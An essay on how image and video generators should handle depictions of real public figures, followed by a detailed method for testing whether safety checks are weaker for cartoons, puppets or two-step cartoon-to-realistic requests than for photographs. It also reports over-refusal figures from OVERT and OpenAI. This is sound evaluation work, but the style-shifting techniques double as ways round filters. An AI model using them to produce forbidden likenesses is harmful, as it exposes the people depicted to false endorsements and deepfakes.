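In 2004, Arnold Schwarzenegger, then governor of California, sued an Ohio company over a bobblehead doll that showed him in a business suit with a gun. Many commentators hoped a court would decide how to balance a politician's control of his image against the public's right to mock him, but the parties settled within months, according to Ochoa's *The Schwarzenegger Bobblehead Case*. CBS News' *Arnold Bobbleheads Disarmed* reported that the company could sell dolls of him as a politician without the gun, and agreed to give part of the proceeds to his after-school charity. The settlement therefore allowed the likeness but arguably removed the joke, since the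 gun combined the governor with the action hero he used to play.

Consent is more complicated when the person has died. After Sora users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr., his daughter Bernice King wrote that many of them "never rose to the level of free speech. They were foolishness", according to Fortune (2025). She pointed out that her father had not been an elected official, and that many states let estates control the use of a dead person's likeness, in some states for up to 100 years. Those laws are meant to prevent unauthorised commercial use. For example, in a case about drawings of the Three Stooges, the California Supreme Court explained that the state's statute covered the use of a dead celebrity's likeness "for commercial purposes".

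OpenAI went further than such laws by letting estates object to any use of a likeness in Sora's cameos. It also agreed to respond "expeditiously" to complaints, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025). But Digital Watch's *MLK estate pushback prompts new Sora 2 guardrails at OpenAI* noted that the company had not settled who counted as a public figure. King's daughter understandably objects to foolish videos of her father, but a family veto could also let a dead dictator's relatives block videos that ridicule him.

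An opt-in rule still needs enforcement. In November 2025 Public Citizen called Sora's system unreliable and easy to bypass, citing unauthorised deepfakes of the actor Bryan Cranston.

### Six questions for each picture

A provider that uses a single test, such as realism or consent, has to treat very different pictures alike. It could instead ask six separate questions. Those listed below come from analysing what the competing rules depend on, and no company has published them as a procedure.

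1. **Can viewers identify a real person?** The hair, clothes, setting, voice and any name all count, as well as the face. If the answer is no, rules about likeness do not apply, but rules about threats or false voting information still might.
2. **Could someone take the image for a record of a real event?** This is a better question than whether it is photorealistic. A lifelike president on a dragon is unlikely to fool anyone, but a puppet with a cloned voice could.
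3. **What is the person doing?** Sitting at a desk is harmless in any style. A sexual scene is degrading in any style.
4. **Does the picture state a false fact?** A provider can check a voting date against an official source. It usually cannot check whether a senator took a bribe, so it needs a separate policy for accusations that it can't verify.
5. **Is the person a child or a private individual?** TikTok's 2023 rules treated nobody under 18 as a public figure, however famous. Jang also wrote that OpenAI chose stronger protections whenever a decision involved young people, though its specific limit on underage public figures covered only photorealistic images.
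6. **Did the user upload a photograph?** An upload lets a generator depict someone it has never encountered, which makes consent more important. It also makes private people easier to target.

The puppet president example shows why it helps to keep these questions separate. Viewers can identify him, nobody would mistake him for the real president, and he is only making an announcement. He is an adult and a public figure, and the user uploaded nothing. The only problem is the wrong date, which would be just as harmful if an invented puppet announced it. A generator that checked each question separately could prompt the user to correct the date and then make the video.

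A provider also has to ask the questions again whenever the user changes the picture, for example by turning a caricature into a photograph.

### Twelve edge cases

The table applies each rule on its own. The verdicts are inferences from how the rules work, and no company has issued them. Under an opt-out rule, the generator makes every picture until somebody objects, so the last column names the person who could stop it. An opt-in rule would block every case with an identifiable person until that person or their estate agreed. Only the candidate who orders a toy of herself has clearly agreed.

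| Request | Ban on all public figures | Ban on photorealistic ones | Harm limits in every style | Who could opt out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bobblehead of a senator for a fan's desk | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed | The senator |
| A puppet president giving a false voting date | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked | The president, though voters suffer the harm |
| A cat with a politician's hair | Blocked if viewers recognise him | Allowed | Allowed | The politician, if viewers recognise him |
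| A cartoon of a dead leader dancing | Blocked if the ban covers the dead | Allowed | Allowed | The leader's estate |
| A toy figure of an actor, sold as merchandise | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked if it implies his approval | The actor |
| A caricature of a minister falling down steps, later redrawn as a photograph | Both blocked | Caricature allowed, photograph blocked | Caricature allowed, photograph blocked | The minister |
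| The cartoon of a senator taking a bribe | Blocked | Allowed | Unclear | The senator |
| A lifelike president riding a dragon | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed | The president |
| A cartoon of a 15-year-old pop star winning a prize | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed | The singer or her parents |
| A friendly caricature of a neighbour, from a photograph uploaded without his consent | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | The neighbour, if the list accepts private people |
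| A puppet governor announcing her resignation in a convincing copy of her voice | Blocked | Allowed if the ban covers only pictures | Blocked | The governor |
| A toy-brick figure that a candidate orders of herself | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed | The candidate |

The total ban blocks almost every picture in these cases because it applies regardless of the picture's purpose. It even stops the candidate from depicting herself as a toy. But it allows the caricature of the neighbour, who never chose public life, because he is not a public figure.

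The cat is difficult for any rule that depends on identity. Famous hair alone can be enough to identify someone, and even a partly non-human character can prompt a lawsuit. The musicians in the California Supreme Court's *Winter v. DC Comics* (2003) sued over villains that were half worm. But many cats have untidy orange fur. A generator that refused to depict any of them would reject many cat owners' requests in order to protect one politician, and letting a few recognisable cats through would do little harm.

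For merchandise, much depends on what the user does afterwards, because the same prompt can produce a toy of an actor that one user keeps at home and another sells. A generator can refuse to depict a box with the actor's forged signature, but it cannot detect a future sale. A provider can forbid unauthorised sales in its terms and act on complaints, which is probably more sensible than refusing every toy.

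Limits on harmful content give the best results in most rows, particularly for the two puppets and the dragon, but they need support from other rules. They allow the neighbour's caricature because it is friendly, although he may dislike a stranger uploading his face. A provider should therefore ask for consent when a user uploads a photograph of a private person, and could reasonably let that person opt out as well.

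The bribe cartoon remains the hardest case. If the provider blocks every accusation it can't verify, it will block much legitimate satire, since cartoonists often accuse politicians of things that nobody has proved. If it allows them all, some users will make cartoons that spread lies. Allowing the cartoon seems the better default when the target is a politician and the drawing could not be mistaken for a record of a real event, because readers can dispute a published cartoon and the senator can sue over it, while a refusal stops the cartoon before anyone can respond. This argument is weaker for a private person, who has less chance of being heard. It does not apply to a false voting date, which the provider can check before anyone misses the election.

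## How to test a safeguard across visual styles

Suppose a provider forbids images, in any style, in which a real person appears to endorse a product without consent. To find out whether its checks enforce this rule as well for cartoons as for photographs, a tester has to change only the style of a request. No published audit of public figures seems to have done this, but researchers have worked out most of the methods while studying other questions.

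### Matching the prompts

Before generating anything, the tester records which version of the written rule is in force and decides whether it allows or forbids each planned request. Otherwise they might see a shocking picture and conclude that the rule must have forbidden it. If a rule bans only photorealistic depictions of politicians, its checks should let through more cartoon depictions than photorealistic ones, and that difference is not a failure. To find an enforcement gap between styles, the tester therefore needs scenes that the rule forbids in every style.

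The tester then chooses people, scenes and styles and combines them all. Requesting twenty politicians in ten forbidden scenes, each as a photograph and as a cartoon, gives 200 matched pairs. In one pair, a senator recommends a weight-loss pill in an advertisement. Because every person appears in every scene in both styles, a very famous senator or an alarming scene affects the results for both styles alike. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025) used the same principle to compare how often image models refused prompts that differed only in the race of the person described.

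The same people should also appear in ten allowed scenes that resemble the forbidden ones. For example, a scene of the senator reading the pill's warning label to a committee pairs well with the advertisement. If the generator refuses both, it is probably reacting to her name or the pill rather than to the false endorsement.

Milder forbidden scenes, such as false endorsements, can reveal a difference between styles, so testers don't need to make sexual pictures of real politicians. They should keep even the milder pictures private. A provider's terms may prohibit deliberate attempts to produce forbidden images, so an outside tester should ask for permission first. In its 2025 tests, OpenAI used vetted outsiders from its own Red Teaming Network and from the company Scale AI.

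Words that describe a style can have other meanings that affect the result. "Caricature" suggests mockery, and "toy" might set off checks meant to protect children. Testing several styles, such as an ink drawing, a felt puppet and an oil painting, makes it easier to tell whether one word caused a result. A generator may also produce a lifelike picture when asked for a cartoon, so graders should record a picture's style separately from whether it breaks the rule. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), a general test of image models, has separate criteria for "Style Control" and "Safety & Compliance".

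Each prompt needs several attempts because a generator can respond differently to the same words. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four text models 20 times each, changing only the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how much the answers vary. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one type of response (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance). Image generators may be more or less consistent. The tester should start a new chat for every attempt and mix the styles in random order, so that an update to the safeguard during testing does not affect only the cartoons.

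Testers also have to decide in advance how to combine repeated attempts at the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues generated two images for each prompt and counted a failure if either was risky. If every image has an independent 20% chance of breaking the rule, this method gives a failure rate of 36%. Counting a failure only when at least two of three images break the rule would give about 10% for the same generator. The first method suits a tester who wants to know what a persistent user could obtain, while the second is less sensitive to a single unlucky image. Either can work for comparing styles if the tester uses the same method for each style.

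After a few attempts per prompt, adding new people and scenes is more useful than repeating the same prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example from language models in which asking each question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third. Asking four times reduces it by half, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

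### What to count

A request can fail to produce a forbidden picture for several reasons. *UniSAFE* (2026) distinguishes a model that declines in words from a surrounding system that returns an error or nothing. A tester should record which of these happened, because a provider would fix them separately. The generator may also return a harmless picture that leaves out the endorsement or the senator, as DALL·E 3 did when ChatGPT removed names from prompts.

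Refusal rates can also depend on which product the tester uses. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, tested DALL·E 3 on harmless prompts that contained sensitive-sounding words. It refused 18.5% of them through the developer API but 51.7% in ChatGPT. The researchers suspected that OpenAI applied stricter filters for the general public.

The test needs three measures:

- the share of forbidden requests that lead to a forbidden picture of the person
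- the share of allowed requests that the system refuses
- the share of viewers who can identify the person without hearing the name

The first two are shares of all requests of that kind, including those that produced no picture. If a generator refuses 190 of 200 forbidden requests and draws the other ten, its failure rate is 5%, even though every picture it made broke the rule.

The third measure determines which pictures count towards the first. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) found that image models often reproduce a celebrity's face but invent a plausible one for a name they do not recognise. A tester who requests a little-known senator advertising a pill may therefore get a picture of a stranger. That picture does not show the senator or harm her reputation, so it should not count as a failure of a likeness rule.

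The picture of the stranger is not a success for the safeguard either. The checks let the request through, and the picture did not show the senator only because the model could not draw her. If the tester counted such pictures as successes, a generator that draws poor cartoons would seem to have good checks. Its failure rate could then jump when the company improved the drawings, even if the checks had not changed. It is better to report these pictures separately.

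To measure recognition, the tester can ask viewers an open question such as "Who, if anyone, does this picture show?" Each viewer should see a given politician in only one style, because seeing a photorealistic version would help them identify the cartoon. At the end, the tester shows a real photograph of the politician and excludes the answers of anyone who cannot name her. The tester might count a picture as a likeness if at least half of the remaining viewers identified her, provided the tester chose this threshold beforehand.

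Some viewers will name a politician whatever picture they are shown. Alper and colleagues made a useful control for this by slightly altering the names of 1,269 public figures, so that Jodie Foster became "Jolie Fuster". Pictures of these invented people would show how often viewers claim to recognise a real person who isn't depicted.

### Human and automated graders

A test of twenty politicians in twenty scenes and two styles, with three attempts at each combination, could produce 2,400 pictures. Testers will want software to grade them, but software often disagrees with people. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) tested three automated safety checkers against labels that two people had agreed on for 400 generated images. The checkers matched the human labels 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of the time.

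Automated graders can also be wrong about who is in a picture. Hoag and colleagues withheld both the name and the original prompt from their grader so that neither could suggest an answer, but it still tended to report celebrities, characters and logos that were not in the pictures. Other models miss people who are there. In *VLMs Need Words* (2026), a version of InternVL3.5 named Barack Obama and Donald Trump in all four pictures of each but could not recognise most other celebrities. If it graded pictures of senators, it would probably record nearly all of them as showing nobody in particular.

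The most serious problem when comparing styles is a grader that is less accurate in one style than in the other. Suppose a generator produces forbidden pictures for 20% of requests in both photographic and cartoon styles. If the grader detects 95% of the forbidden photographs but only 60% of the forbidden cartoons, the tester would measure rates of 19% for photographs and 12% for cartoons, and wrongly conclude that the safeguard works better on cartoons.

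In *AnimalFarm*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) tested five automated detectors on hateful images that use animals or a toy character in place of people. The best detector found only 73.9% of them. *AnimalFarm* illustrates the problem with a scene that one classifier scored 0.734 for hatefulness with a human subject and 0.342 with a cat. Human annotators agreed with one another 96.0% of the time, but they had already reviewed the human versions of the scenes. That is reasonable when judging hatefulness, but it would ruin a test of recognition.

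People should therefore grade a random sample of pictures in each style, so that the tester can estimate the automated judge's errors separately for photographs and cartoons. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) sets out a statistical method for deciding whether a failure rate is below a safety limit when the automated judge is imperfect. Using several judges also helps. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that, in a safety test of chatbots, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall result, and the wording of the grading prompt for less than 0.5%.

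Better software for recognising stylised faces may make testing cheaper. *AIFR* (2026) mentions Stylized-Face and StyleID, which provide data for recognising people across styles. StyleID also includes a measure of identity. But human viewers should remain the standard, because the rule is meant to protect a senator from what people think they see.

### Reporting both kinds of error

Counting only forbidden pictures would give a perfect score to a generator that refuses every request. In OpenAI's red-team tests of March 2025, letting the chat model refuse requests as well raised the score for avoiding unsafe output ("not_unsafe") from 0.955 to 0.971 but lowered the score for accepting allowed requests ("not_overrefuse") from 0.941 to 0.856.

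The rate of unsafe output fell by about a third, from 4.5% to 2.9%, while the rate of mistaken refusals rose from 5.9% to 14.4%. For 1,000 forbidden and 1,000 allowed requests, that would mean 16 fewer unsafe pictures and 85 more mistaken refusals. These counts are rough because OpenAI did not publish how many conversations each score was based on.

A test should report, for each visual style, how often the safeguard allows forbidden images and how often it refuses harmless ones. If it reported only the first rate, a provider could close the gap between cartoons and other styles by refusing every cartoon of a politician, and the results would not show that harmless cartoons were refused too.

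### A worked example

The following results are invented. A tester has made 200 matched pairs of forbidden requests and counts a request as passing if it produces a forbidden picture in which viewers recognise the person.

| | Photograph passes | Photograph does not pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Cartoon passes** | 30 | 18 |
| **Cartoon does not pass** | 4 | 148 |

Of the 200 pairs, 48 cartoons (24%) and 34 photographs (17%) pass, a gap of 7 percentage points. The 30 pairs in which both versions pass are failures of the safeguard, but they don't contribute to the gap. It comes from the 18 pairs in which only the cartoon passes and the 4 in which only the photograph passes: (18 − 4)/200 = 7%.

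The exact McNemar test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, estimates how easily chance could produce such an imbalance. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, explain that it uses only the pairs whose two results differ, here 22. If style made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of 4 or fewer heads in 22 tosses is

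(1 + 22 + 231 + 1,540 + 7,315) / 2^22 = 9,109 / 4,194,304 ≈ 0.0022

The five numbers in brackets count the ways to get zero, one, two, three and four heads. The imbalance could have gone in either direction, so we double the result and get p ≈ 0.004. If style had no effect, about four tests in a thousand would produce an imbalance at least this large. Fagerland and colleagues consider the exact test too cautious and prefer a variant called mid-p, which gives about 0.003 here.

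A p-value can be small even when the gap is small. If the same 22 pairs had differed among 2,000, the p-value would be the same, but the gap would be only 0.7 points. The tester should therefore also report a 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the gap. In the original example, it runs from about 2.5 to 11.5 points.

Both calculations assume that the pairs are independent, but they are not, because the 200 pairs reuse the same 20 politicians and ten scenes. Suppose 17 of the 18 cartoon-only passes involve the same two senators, whom the checks happen to recognise badly in drawings. The tester would then have learned very little about politicians in general.

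On three tests of language models, Miller found that allowing for related questions made standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an average, between 1.1 and 3 times as large. If the standard error tripled in the invented example, the interval would stretch from about −6.5 to 20.5 points, and the apparent gap could easily be chance. One remedy is to recalculate the gap many times from random selections of politicians and scenes, rather than of individual results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) selects whole questions in the same way, because several paraphrases of one question are not independent evidence.

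As a control, the same work compares two samples from one unchanged model. A tester of image generators could likewise run the photograph requests twice and compare the results. If the two sets differed by 7 points, the difference between cartoons and photographs would mean little.

OpenAI used the exact McNemar test in September 2026 to compare its new image models with Images 2.0. One new model showed unsafe images for 1.09% of prompts and Images 2.0 for 1.64%, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI also compared two new models on three outcomes in nine policy areas, which makes 54 comparisons, and did not adjust for their number. At the usual 5% threshold, chance could make two or three of them look significant. A tester who compares several styles across many scenes has the same problem and should choose the main comparison in advance.

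A generator that produces no forbidden pictures in a test may still produce them in use. Suppose 200 independent forbidden requests yield none. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the "rule of three", which puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval at about 3/n after no events in n trials. For 200 trials that is 1.5%. A generator that fails 1.5% of the time has about a one-in-twenty chance of completing 200 trials without a failure, since 0.985^200 ≈ 0.05. Over a million such requests, it would produce about 15,000 forbidden pictures. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 independent trials without a failure. Sending the same 200 prompts fifteen times would not be equivalent, because the repeats would not be independent.

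### Existing benchmarks

*OVERT*, released in May 2025, is the most developed benchmark of over-refusal for image generators. Cheng and colleagues used a language model to write 4,600 harmless prompts in nine categories and turned some into 1,785 harmful counterparts. On a smaller set of the harmless prompts, the average refusal rate ranged from 2.0% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 to 51.7% for DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT. ChatGPT refused 88% of those prompts in the category for individuals' privacy, where one harmless example is a driving record for James Bond.

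Systems that handled harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898 (1 would mean identical orderings). The five systems are old now, so the figures are mainly useful as a warning that a generator may look safer just because it refuses more.

*OVERT* does not vary style systematically, and its pairs can mix up style with whether a prompt should be allowed. In one pair, the harmless prompt describes a video game about drug smuggling, and the harmful one describes smugglers planning in a real warehouse. Two generators refused the game and accepted the warehouse. The mistake could be about drugs, games or the exact wording, and it's impossible to tell which from this pair because the setting and the correct verdict change together. A matched test would change the style but keep the correct verdict the same.

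Cheng and colleagues also showed that testers can adapt the prompt-generation instructions to a different policy, such as one that allows copyrighted works only if their authors have died. A provider that permits caricature could use the same method to write requests about politicians that its policy allows.

Most other recent benchmarks focus on harmful requests. *FVH-Bench* (2026) covers images that are harmful because of how someone could use them, and eleven generators refused an average of only 2.45% of its requests. Like Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, it was built around risky prompts, so low refusal rates on it do not show how a generator treats harmless caricatures.

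*AnimalFarm* comes closer to testing style. Chu and colleagues put five kinds of character into the same hateful scenes and ran every item three times. But they replaced members of social groups with animals or toys rather than drawing the same public figure in different styles.

*UnsafeBench* (2024), an older benchmark, varied style directly. It used Stable Diffusion to redraw unsafe pictures as oil paintings at six strengths, and judged each version by its content regardless of style. The change in style affected classifiers trained only on real-world images. The experiment tested classifiers, not complete generators, but a provider could use the same method on its own output check. It could make a forbidden picture of a senator gradually more painterly, then compare the point at which the check stops flagging it with the point at which viewers stop recognising her.

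### What video adds

Video tests should vary the picture and the voice separately. This takes four versions of each scene, showing a senator either photographically or as a felt puppet, with either a neutral voice or an imitation of her own. If the checks miss only the puppet with the imitated voice, the weakness probably lies in how they handle sound. Viewers can also help separate the cues if one group watches the clip without sound, another only listens and a third does both.

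The recognition test should also use versions of the clip without the senator's name on the screen. Captions and speech can change whether a clip breaks the rule. A puppet holding a bottle of pills may be harmless until a caption or voice adds "I take these every day." The tester should therefore keep captions and speech identical across styles and judge the whole clip against the rule.

A clip may also begin as a drawing and become lifelike, or show the senator's face only at the end. Graders should record when viewers can first identify her, when the scene first breaks the rule and what the style is at each point. An automated grader that examines one frame every two seconds has a one-in-four chance of catching a shot that lasts half a second. A clip counts as one trial however many of its frames break the rule, because neighbouring frames are almost identical.

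A tester might ask a video generator to make a cartoon and then, in a second request, turn it into realistic footage. If the generator does not complete the first step, the tester should still count the second as a request that produced no video. Otherwise, a generator that stops most attempts at the cartoon stage would get no credit for them, and its result would depend entirely on the few that reached the second step. Chu and colleagues used this counting method when they tested still images in two-step conversations.
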